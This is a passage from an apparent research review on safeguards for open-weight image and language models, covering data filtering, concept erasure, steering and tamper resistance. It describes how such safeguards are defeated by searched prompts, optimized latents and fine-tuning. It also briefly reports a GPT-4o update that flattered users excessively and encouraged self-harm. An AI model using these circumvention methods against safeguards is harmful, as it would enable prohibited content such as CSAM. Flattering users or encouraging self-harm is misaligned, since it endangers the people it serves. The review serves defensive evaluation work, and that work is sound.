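Their full filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set, and these made up 91.58% of documents in the main training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest and rejects those above a threshold. Because so few documents reach the classifier, the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

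The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate phase with more instructional and specialist text. A "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two listed terms. A "weak" version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the last one. The models scored as follows:

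| Training data | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, each answer rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. The filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when all four answers were shown together, but lost most or all of it when they rated each answer separately.

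The separate ratings are probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model can often guess a multiple-choice answer from its form. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them, but some clues may have remained. The unfiltered model beat guessing by only 11 points on the separate ratings, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would limit a much more capable model.

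### Trying to put the subject back

The team next fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates). Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards in the comparison.

Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, so the filter's effect should survive when another developer adapts the model for an ordinary task. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject.

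O'Brien and colleagues also ran latent-space tests, which optimize the model's internal states while the weights stay fixed. These tests come closest to the searches over latents in image generators. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models held up well, and better than models with circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, the optimization was surprisingly effective, and a strengthened form of circuit breaking resisted it better than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the optimization taught the models general tricks for multiple choice, which would explain why it failed when the models could not compare the answers. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the latent-space tests better than models with either one alone.

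The filter's clearest weakness was that models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary, even though they had not learned the subject in training. A model connected to a search tool could read about the subject in the same way. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

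O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the same sources directly, so the model would add little. That seems right for a model that only repeats what it finds, but it is less reassuring for a stronger model that can explain a difficult paper or combine several.

In the last phase of training, the team added invented documents that replaced the missing facts with false ones. They hoped this would make the subject harder to relearn, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on these documents often raised the biology scores, perhaps because the models became familiar with the style of the questions.

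### The price of the missing data

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is a large number compared with earlier tests, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not large in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time. That assumes the person doing the fine-tuning already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, since the proxy benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

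Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data are freely available. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. The team trained such models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on public sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

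Recovery took more resources for larger models, so the resources needed might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether optimizing the inputs could recover anything. It suggests that a developer should consider how easily a misuser could get the data that was filtered out. If that data is public and well organised, the filter may delay a capable misuser by only a day.

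The filtering method also affects how durable the result is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. With token removal, an article about farming that mentions a disease would lose only the medical words. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

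Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document removal. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents but found a far larger advantage over safeguards added later, so developers can't assume that every document filter will be as durable as theirs.

### The disappointing result for gpt-oss

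Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective. OpenAI had reused the filters from an older model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than its general ability would predict, but it didn't.

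This is weak evidence against filtering as O'Brien and colleagues did it. Their strong filter discarded every document it flagged, whereas if a thousand documents state a fact, about five hundred still state it after the dataset is halved, and that may be enough for a large model. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect. OpenAI concluded only that filtering had not led to "easy wins", and added that a misuser might not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology either.

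The result is still a reason for caution when a developer says it has "filtered" its data. Casper and colleagues note that developers' documentation often omits how much data the filter removed. Without that figure and a comparison with an unfiltered model, an evaluator can't tell whether the filtering was thorough or had no effect.

### Filtering out pictures of children

An image generator may be able to draw CSAM without having seen any, if it has learned from separate pictures what children and adult sexual content look like. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025), accepted for the 2026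 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tests whether removing the pictures of children works.

Testing with CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so the team used "child wearing glasses" as a stand-in. They removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures of adults with glasses, and tested whether the model could still combine the concepts of "child" and "glasses".

The first difficulty was identifying which pictures showed children. The team compared more than 20 automatic detectors on labelled pictures, counting drawings and partial views of children as well as photographs. The best detector, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a training set of billions of pictures, it would still miss millions that show children.

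Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch on two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, with and without the filter. They estimated that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger. People rated the generated images without knowing how the team had made them.

With simple prompts, the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset needed 12 tries for a 95% chance of producing at least one child wearing glasses, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed 9. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, about 22% and 28% of single attempts succeeded, respectively. Prompts improved by an automatic search reduced the number of tries to 9 and 7. The unfiltered models needed only a few tries fewer.

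Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without the filter. But fine-tuning removed more than half of that difference, and the filtered models needed at most one more try than the unfiltered ones. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models.

"None" is a fair description for anyone who can fine-tune the model or download a modified version. The filter reduced the success rate for people who only type prompts, but not by enough to stop someone who keeps trying. Using glasses as a stand-in for the prohibited content adds uncertainty too, because glasses change a picture much less, and the team acknowledges that models may handle the two differently.

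Even a perfect detector would not have stopped a model from learning the filtered content through fine-tuning. To imitate perfect filtering, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was trained, so the model could not have seen any pictures of it. Neither its name nor about 20 different descriptions produced a recognisable Sprigatito. After the team fine-tuned the model on a small collection of pictures, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

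The prompt results in that test support the idea that a model can't easily draw what was missing from its training data. They don't show how a perfectly filtered generator would respond to optimized embeddings or latents, which often brought back erased objects in tests by Weng and colleagues. Sprigatito would make a good control for testing this, because any recognisable result would have to come from the search itself or from parts the model had already learned.

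### Assembling a picture from lawful parts

Filtering worked much better for biology than for pictures of children wearing glasses, partly because the biology filter was stricter. It could discard every suspicious document, while the child detector missed at least 6% of its targets. Another reason is that a technical fact is precise and may appear in only a few documents. A model that has never read it usually can't work out the missing number or step from knowing the surrounding subject. A picture doesn't depend on such a fact, and a generator can often build it from parts that it learned separately.

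Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, give a simple example of this ability. They trained a generator on handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 were always thin, while 5 to 9 could be thin or thick. They designed the generator to learn thickness separately from the identity of the digit. It could then draw thick versions of 0 to 4, although the training data contained none. Developers want this ability because it lets a model draw an astronaut on a horse, but it also means that a model can still generate a combination after developers remove every example of it from the training data.

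*No Safe Dose* measured the effect with a larger range of unwanted pictures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on datasets that differed in their share of unsafe images. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, and had a classifier judge the results:

| Training images judged unsafe | Generated images judged unsafe |
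|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every flagged image lowered the rate of unsafe images by only about ten points from its highest level. Friedrich and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that discarded any image flagged by at least one of four classifiers. This removed 14.7% of the collection, but the trained model still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. They attribute most of these unsafe images to the generator's ability to combine what it has learned.

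Some of it may have simpler causes. Other classifiers still judged about 1% of the strictly filtered images to be unsafe, and the table shows that a similar share can add four points. "Unsafe" also covered weapons and disasters, which a model can easily assemble from ordinary scenes, so the rate would probably be lower for a narrower category. Even so, a developer can't infer from a clean training set that the generator is unable to draw something prohibited.

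The figures also show that partial filtering can have little effect. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5.0% lowered the rate by less than one point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four. If language models behave similarly, halving the biology data in gpt-oss was unlikely to achieve much.

Filtering has a similar limit in text models. Removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made language models resist producing it, and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which don't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering would probably work poorly for many prohibited pictures, which are more like tendencies than precise knowledge because the model needs only familiar shapes and a prompt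 that combines them.

A developer could remove a broader part of the combination. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier generator whose developers filtered out all pictures of people and then could not get it to draw people. Such a model would be much harder to misuse through prompts, but few people would choose it over an ordinary generator.

### What legitimate users lose

The loss of quality depends mainly on how much training data the developer removes. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss after removing the 1.2% of images that one classifier had flagged. Rajan and colleagues removed far more of ImageNet, treating 131 categories of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 as restricted. A generator trained only on the safe categories produced less varied images of those categories than one trained on everything, with a score of 0.57 against 0.68.

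They explain that a model also learns about shadows, camera angles and how hands hold objects from a photograph of a firearm. They instead train on all the data and steer what is specific to the restricted concepts into a separate part of the network, which the developer removes after training. The resulting model scored 0.70 for variety and drew the restricted categories in almost none of the test images. The method works only for concepts the developer listed before training.

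Average quality scores can also hide losses in particular subjects. After Creţu and colleagues filtered images of children out of the training data, most overall measurements barely changed. But one of the two filtered models was worse at drawing playgrounds, and both drew older women when asked for a "mother". Using a detector with fewer false alarms avoided some of these changes but caused others. A developer who filters out a concept should therefore test how well the model draws lawful subjects that often appear beside it.

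Text filters also discard harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 8.42% of the main training documents. When they added the classifier and set it to reject only documents it rated more likely than not to be about the subject, the share fell to 0.94%, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. Rathi and Radford's token filter avoids much of this loss, but it still slightly reduced their model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

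Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on data with only individual tokens removed learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model did.

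In some fields, harmful and useful knowledge may be too closely connected to separate. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where defenders need to understand how attacks work. They also warn that a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

Companies that build on another developer's open-weight model cannot filter its original training data, and their fine-tuning can weaken the safety that developer achieved through filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of safe photographs, its rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 percentage points. Anyone who adapts a filtered image generator, even for an ordinary purpose, therefore needs to retest it before release.

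## Safeguards added after training

Many developers start from a finished generator, often somebody else's, and didn't control what it learned. They can still edit its weights or add code that runs while it generates. An edit to the weights comes with every download of the edited model, and removing it takes fine-tuning or some other deliberate change. A user who runs the model locally can leave out the added code. An edit protects people only if the unedited model is hard to get, because if a developer erases a concept from a generator that is already public, the old copies can still draw it.

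### Training against searched inputs

Concept erasure tends to fail on inputs missing from its training, so one remedy is to include more of them. Receler and STEREO do this by searching for prompts that bring the erased concept back and training the model against them.

The resulting resistance extends somewhat beyond text prompts. In a harder version of their test, Weng and colleagues used embeddings prepared on the original model. The rate at which the erased object returned rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE, neither of which trains against searched prompts. For Receler, it rose only slightly from 12.4%. But Receler often failed against learned embeddings and inverted latents prepared with white-box access to the erased model.

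A developer could also include embeddings and latents in the training. That would take more computation and probably do more damage to the model's other abilities, and it would still cover only the kinds of input the developer thought of.

### Training on the noise that fails

Komaei Koma and colleagues apply the same idea to the initial noise. Most erasure methods draw noise at random during training. If the concept returns from only one noise sample in 50, training on the other 49 does almost nothing to erase it. Training for longer is a poor solution because every update risks harming unrelated abilities.

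Their method, adaptive noise sampling, looks for the noise that still fails. At each training step, the half-erased model generates images from 20 random noises, and a detector scores each image for the unwanted concept. The program then trains on only the four highest-scoring cases, giving each one the weight

*w* = *A* / *Ā*

where *A* is the detector's score for that image and *Ā* is the average score of all 20. If the average is 0.1, an image that scores 0.8 gets a weight of 8. The developer is running the kind of search that a misuser might run, but using the results to repair the model. The method changes only how training picks its noise, so it can be added to any erasure method that trains in repeated steps.

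The team added it to four such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts that had passed with one fixed seed, nudity re-emerged with other seeds 67.2% less often on average. That figure averages four relative reductions, and the largest came from ACE, whose rate had only been 4% to begin with. Total failures over 20 seeds fell by 61.4% on average. The table shows the rates before and after:

| Method | Failures over 20 random seeds, by detector | Failures over 20 random seeds, by human annotators | Success of prompts searched with white-box access |
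|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% to 5.0% | 24.0% to 2.8% | 76.4% to 23.3% |
| ACE | 12.3% to 1.5% | 24.6% to 1.2% | 2.8% to 2.4% |
| EAP | 28.6% to 16.0% | 37.0% to 18.6% | 21.7% to 15.6% |
| Receler | 17.3% to 8.2% | 33.0% to 21.8% | 19.1% to 11.9% |

The evaluation used a different detector from the one that guided training, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned to exploit weaknesses in the training detector. Human labels also show an improvement. Compared with the evaluation detector's results, the gain is larger for ESD and ACE but smaller for Receler, whose failures fell by about a third according to the human labels and about half according to the detector.

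Even with ACE's 1.5%, the best result, a user who generated 100 images would probably get at least one failure. The figures for searched prompts aren't upper limits. After the improvement, a search without access to ESD's weights still succeeded 35.6% of the time, more often than the white-box search. The two searches used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who reported only the white-box figure would have understated the problem.

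The method added one to three hours to training runs that had taken three to five hours on one data-centre graphics card. Most of the benefit came from a small search. Testing four noises per step and training on the worst one cut ACE's failures from 491 to 119 out of 4,000 images. The standard setting cut them to 60, and doubling it only cut them to 52. The method also helped when the team made the detector less reliable by adding heavy noise to its input images. ESD then failed in 308 images, compared with 510 without the method.

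Results on newer generators were weaker. Total failures fell by 24.7% on Stable Diffusion 3, leaving nudity in 23.5% of images, and by 29.8% on FLUX.1 [dev], leaving it in 17.6%. These remaining failures occurred without anyone searching for them. The team used a different erasure method on each model, so the smaller gains may come from the methods and not from the generators.

Komaei Koma and colleagues do not claim to have removed the concept in the worst case. They tested random seeds and prompts found by search, but not optimized noise, which is an important omission for a defense built around noise.

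### Replacing a layer

*Concept Removal in Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes a method for erasing concepts from newer generators, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity, which builds pictures piece by piece.

All of these models have an internal bottleneck layer. The researchers replace it with a transcoder, which they train to give the same outputs. Unlike the original layer, the transcoder computes these outputs using many separate features, each of which is active for particular content. If a few features respond to one artist's brushwork, the developer can disable them and leave the features for trees, faces and lighting unchanged. Developers can remove more concepts later in the same way.

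The filter is part of the model, so a user can't simply delete it as they could an external filter. CISPA describes it as persistent under white-box access. This is an advantage over steering code, but it is weaker than tamper resistance, because someone with the weights can still retrain the model or search for inputs that express the concept through other features. CISPA reports that the method is robust to adversarial prompts and preserves image quality. A developer considering it for an open release would also need results for learned embeddings, optimized latents and fine-tuning.

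### The price in other abilities

Erasure that is harder to undo usually does more damage to the model's other concepts. Lu and colleagues measured this damage by asking each edited model for concepts that had not been erased and counting how often a classifier recognised them. The next table lists those scores beside the highest rate at which the erased concept returned in any column of the earlier table of their results.

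| Method | Highest rate for the erased concept | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 52.2% |

With STEREO, harmless requests produced a recognisable result only about half the time. Komaei Koma and colleagues' unedited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 78.2% on a similar test with everyday objects. If that is a fair baseline, UCE lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and STEREO by about 25. Few people would choose a generator that had lost a third of its accuracy on everything else, and many would go back to an older model with no safeguard.

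The trade-off between failure rate and accuracy varies by method, however. ESD's highest failure rate was roughly half of UCE's, and its accuracy was less than five points lower. Task Vector did better than STEREO on both measures. STEREO had the lowest failure rates of the six against prompts, so it may suit a hosted service whose users can only type. For an open release, where people control every input, these results favour Task Vector. They come from 13 concepts on one old model, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

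Better targeting can also reduce the damage that erasing one object does to others. When Komaei Koma and colleagues erased everyday objects with Receler, adding adaptive noise sampling raised accuracy on the other objects from 72.5% to 79.9%, about the level of the unedited model. The erased object appeared only slightly more often, in 0.7% of images instead of 0.1%. The other three methods gained much less, and did slightly worse when a different detector guided the training.

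### Steering during sampling

A host can avoid editing the weights and correct each image as it forms. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, take advantage of the rough preview of the finished picture that each denoising step provides. A safety model scores the preview, and the program follows the score's gradient back to the encoded prompt:

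*c* ← *c* + *ρ*∇*g*

Here *c* is the encoded prompt, *g* is the safety score of the preview, and *ρ* sets the size of the correction. The gradient ∇*g* gives the direction in which changing the encoded prompt raises the safety score fastest. The generator then continues with the corrected prompt.

Na and colleagues also tried shifting the latent directly. On ordinary captions, this made the set of images less realistic by a standard measure, while correcting the encoded prompt did not. They use a small artificial example to explain the difference. A safety score can rank pictures correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. That exaggeration carries over directly into a shifted latent, whereas the generator turns a corrected prompt into the kind of picture it has already learned to produce.

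The strongest evidence comes from prompts that an earlier search had designed to produce violent images. At the strongest setting, the share of images judged safe rose as follows:

| Generator | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% |
| SDXL | 4% | 77% |
| LCM, a fast generator | 2% | 80% |

One model steered the images and another judged them. Images generated from ordinary captions matched the text almost as well as before. But between a fifth and a third of the images from hostile prompts were still unsafe, so a host would need to check the finished images too.

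For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images rated safe rose from 8% to as much as 92%. The same detector guided the generation and scored the images, which may inflate the result, although Na and colleagues also report a check with a second detector.

Steering requires more time and memory from the host. A batch of four images took 15.8 seconds without it and between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds with it, depending on the setting. Memory use rose from about 8 to 45 gigabytes, though storing the numbers at half precision cut this to about 23 gigabytes with little effect on safety. An older steering method that needs only 13.5 gigabytes made 76% of the images safe, close to the 79% that Na and colleagues' method achieved in similar time, but it changed the pictures considerably more.

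In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) correct the preview itself and score it with CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. The host lists the concepts to avoid, so two services could run the same generator under different rules. The program corrects the preview only when its score passes a threshold, so most harmless pictures come out unchanged and an unreliable score does less damage. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report fewer explicit images with a minor loss of quality, but describe the work as a proof of concept.

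Neither approach does much to stop a user who starts from a picture that already contains the concept, as in image editing. Weng and colleagues designed IRECE for this case. Partway through denoising, it uses the model's cross-attention to find where the erased concept is forming and replaces only those areas of the latent with fresh random noise. If an airplane is reappearing in a photograph of a runway, the model has to redraw that patch without traces of the airplane to guide it, while the runway and sky stay much as they were.

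In the hardest test, with inverted latents and white-box access, IRECE reduced the share of images showing the erased object from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Weng and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 40%", which understates their results, since the drops were 40.5 to 57.8 percentage points. Airplanes, birds and ships mostly vanished, while cats, dogs and cars tended to turn into something else.

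The object still appeared in at least a third of the images. The latents had been prepared without regard to IRECE, so the test was not an adaptive evaluation. IRECE also relies on cross-attention, so it would need redesigning for FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.

A host can combine steering with edited weights. When Na and colleagues added their steering method to a generator already trained to avoid violence, it improved the results more than other steering methods did. A developer who also plans to release the weights has to judge the edit without the steering.

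### Resistance to fine-tuning

Some developers try to make a model's weights hard to retrain. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defenses for language models. They fine-tuned each model until it answered more than 60% of a set of proxy questions about dangerous biology. All ten defenses failed once the team varied an ordinary training setting. At the fastest setting, an unprotected model reached the threshold in 10 steps. The nine models with safeguards added after training took between 20 and 66 steps, and a model trained on filtered data took about 126. These delays are too short to stop anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model.

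The results for images were similar. After ESD was used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model still produced nudity in 32 of 205 test images. Light fine-tuning raised that to an average of 119. An earlier defense meant to prevent such retraining reduced the average to 62, still about twice the number before fine-tuning.

The February paper also introduces a defense that leaves the model's outputs practically unchanged but makes ordinary fine-tuning break down. With this defense, none of the 205 images showed nudity after retraining. The researchers count a model that collapses during training as a success, so the retrained generator probably no longer worked properly. That would still hinder a misuser, but the defense is not specific to harmful training data. Many people download open weights to fine-tune them, and the defense would also hinder legitimate users, such as a studio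 that wanted to teach the generator its own characters.

The paper then proves that a skilled attacker can undo this defense, and a broad class of others that work by slowing training, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Strengthening the defense helps little because the attacker's effort grows with the logarithm of the defense's strength, so raising the strength from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would only about double the effort. Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidental damage to a safeguard but offers limited security against someone determined to remove it.

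A second paper questions whether removing the knowledge itself would solve the problem. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) built a tiny model whose outputs carried no information about a task. It still learned the task in a single training step, because everything the task required was already in place except one number. Similarly, a model can contain no information about a forbidden subject and still need little training to learn it.

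The team also retested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. After a short fine-tuning run, the filtered model answered 45.3% of new questions correctly and the unfiltered one 60.0%. They then rewrote the filtered model's weights in a different form that gives the same answers, and repeated the run. The filtered model then answered 54.0% of the new questions correctly, and it matched the unfiltered model on the questions used for training.

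The October paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a gap of six points remained on new questions and each figure averages only three runs. The runs were also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. But the experiment shows that a model's apparent resistance can depend on the form in which its developer stored the weights, so a tester who fine-tunes only the released form may overestimate that resistance.

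The October results concern retraining, and the paper notes that they don't undermine limits on what a model reveals without it. Filtering can therefore still help against searches over prompts or latents, even if it does little against fine-tuning. The February defense can help against fine-tuning but does little against these searches, because it leaves the model's outputs practically unchanged for every input. A study from May 2026 found that safeguards hardened against fine-tuning could still fail at inference time.

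### What each defense has faced

The last column of this table lists gaps in the evaluations described above. Most concern newer generators or a searcher who knows the defense and targets it.

| Defense | Can a local user switch it off? | Tested against | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure trained against searched prompts (Receler, STEREO) | No | Searched prompts, learned embeddings, and latents or half-finished pictures containing the concept | The same inputs on newer generators |
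| Adaptive noise sampling | No | Random seeds on four generators, and searched prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Optimized noise, learned embeddings, inverted latents and fine-tuning |
| Layer replacement | No | Adversarial prompts on newer generators | No results reported by CISPA's summary for optimized latents or fine-tuning |
| Steering by a safety score | Yes | Prompts and embeddings from existing attack methods | A search designed around the steering |
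| IRECE | Yes | Inverted latents on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents optimized with IRECE in mind, and newer generators |
| Making fine-tuning break down | No, but a skilled attacker can undo it | Ordinary fine-tuning, and an attack designed to undo it | Searches over inputs, which it is not designed to stop |

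## Deciding whether to release the weights and the classifier

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after finding a fault in it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to collect its safety evidence before the release.

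Few developers publish such evidence. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one (OpenAI, for gpt-oss) reported a test of harmful fine-tuning, and none described a staged release or a way to trace copies. Among the image and video generators in the same review, only the developers of FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x mentioned choosing data with safety in mind, in one to three sentences each. Developers may take safety measures that they don't document.

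### The release of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind FLUX, released FLUX.2 [dev], a generator and image editor with 32 billion parameters, on 25 November 2025, and the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models on 15 January 2026, according to its *FLUX.2* repository. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), published that February, gives a fuller account of one of its decisions, including the safeguards and tests behind it. The company reported all the results itself, from tests it hired an outside firm, Cinder, to run.

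The safeguards come in four layers. Before training, the company filtered out several categories of nudity and pornography, and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM. After training, it fine-tuned the models repeatedly to suppress NCII and CSAM in pictures generated from text and in edits of uploaded pictures. It supplies filters with the open weights, and the licences for its most capable open models require deployers to use filters. After release, it looks for misuse, sends takedown requests and may ban offending users. On its hosted service, it also runs filters, labels pictures as AI-generated and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the United States.

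Data filtering and fine-tuning are the only safeguards that still apply when someone runs FLUX.2 on their own hardware. A licence deters only people who expect the developer to find them.

Cinder tested five models at early, intermediate and final stages of development, using nearly 4,000 prompts in all. Some prompts asked outright for prohibited pictures, while others disguised the request or tried to assemble the picture from harmless parts. In the editing tests, the prompts included one or more pictures and requested a prohibited change. Human labelers judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other companies.

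Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight generators, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The [klein] models had the fewest, and further tests suggested that ordinary moderation by a host could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities.

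The company then chose two kinds of licence. FLUX.2 [dev] and the two [klein] models with 9 billion parameters are free for personal and research use but not for commercial use. The two [klein] models with 4 billion parameters have an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows a business to build a commercial service on them without a filter. The good test results for [klein] make the Apache licence easier to defend, but the smallest models are also the easiest to run at home.

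### How far the FLUX.2 figures go

All the headline figures are relative. A tenth of a rival's rate would be one prompt in 25 if the rival produced prohibited pictures for 40% of the prompts, but one in 1,000 if it did so for 1%. If an early version had failed on 1,000 of 3,800 prompts, reductions of 77% and 98% would leave 230 and 20 failures. These outcomes would call for different decisions, so a developer should publish the absolute rates too.

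The comparison with rivals probably favours FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings to refine its fine-tuning between tests, and the other companies did not have that chance. A guard model can do well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones, and the same may be true of a generator. Cinder could have checked this by withholding one set of prompts, or better still one kind of attack, from Black Forest Labs until the end. Some rivals could only generate or only edit, so Cinder tested them on just one of the two tasks.

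A faster model also gives a misuser more attempts. Black Forest Labs advertises [klein] as taking less than a second per picture on a home graphics card. At that speed, the weekend misuser in the earlier threat model could make at least 172,800 pictures in 48 hours instead of 34,560. For a 95% chance that none of them gets past the safeguard, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 3.4 million. A test with 3,800 prompts can compare models, but it is far too small to establish a rate that low.

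The listed tests varied the prompts and the input pictures, but not the initial noise or the latent. They therefore resemble misuse of a hosted service more than misuse by someone with the weights, who can also search over the noise and the latent. Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects the safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computation needed for misuse. That is plausible, but light fine-tuning has usually undone safeguards added after training, so the expectation needs a test. The company could test it without making any prohibited pictures, by suppressing a harmless concept in the same way and measuring how much fine-tuning is needed to restore it.

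The results are still good evidence that FLUX.2 resists ordinary and disguised requests better than its rivals do. That matters for people who might come across prohibited content by accident, for casual misusers, and for businesses that keep the filters running.

### Between full release and no release

A developer with doubts about an open release can offer the model only as a hosted service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* documentation describes three checks that this allows: one classifier screens the request, another screens any picture the user uploads, and a final check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI can replace any of these when it finds a fault. But users have to send their pictures to the company, and outside researchers cannot examine the weights.

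Casper and colleagues recommend considering a staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for unexpected uses. The developer might start with a small group of testers, then open a hosted service, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages go well. At one stage, customers could fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see realistic misuse before the weights are public. The law rules this out for CSAM, so the developer would have to rely on a harmless stand-in.

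Users of a hosted service can rarely adjust the noise or the latent, so a hosted stage of six months without incidents would be weak evidence about what a search with white-box access could find. Someone planning misuse can also behave well until the weights are released. The developer needs to run its own white-box tests during the hosted stage, and to decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

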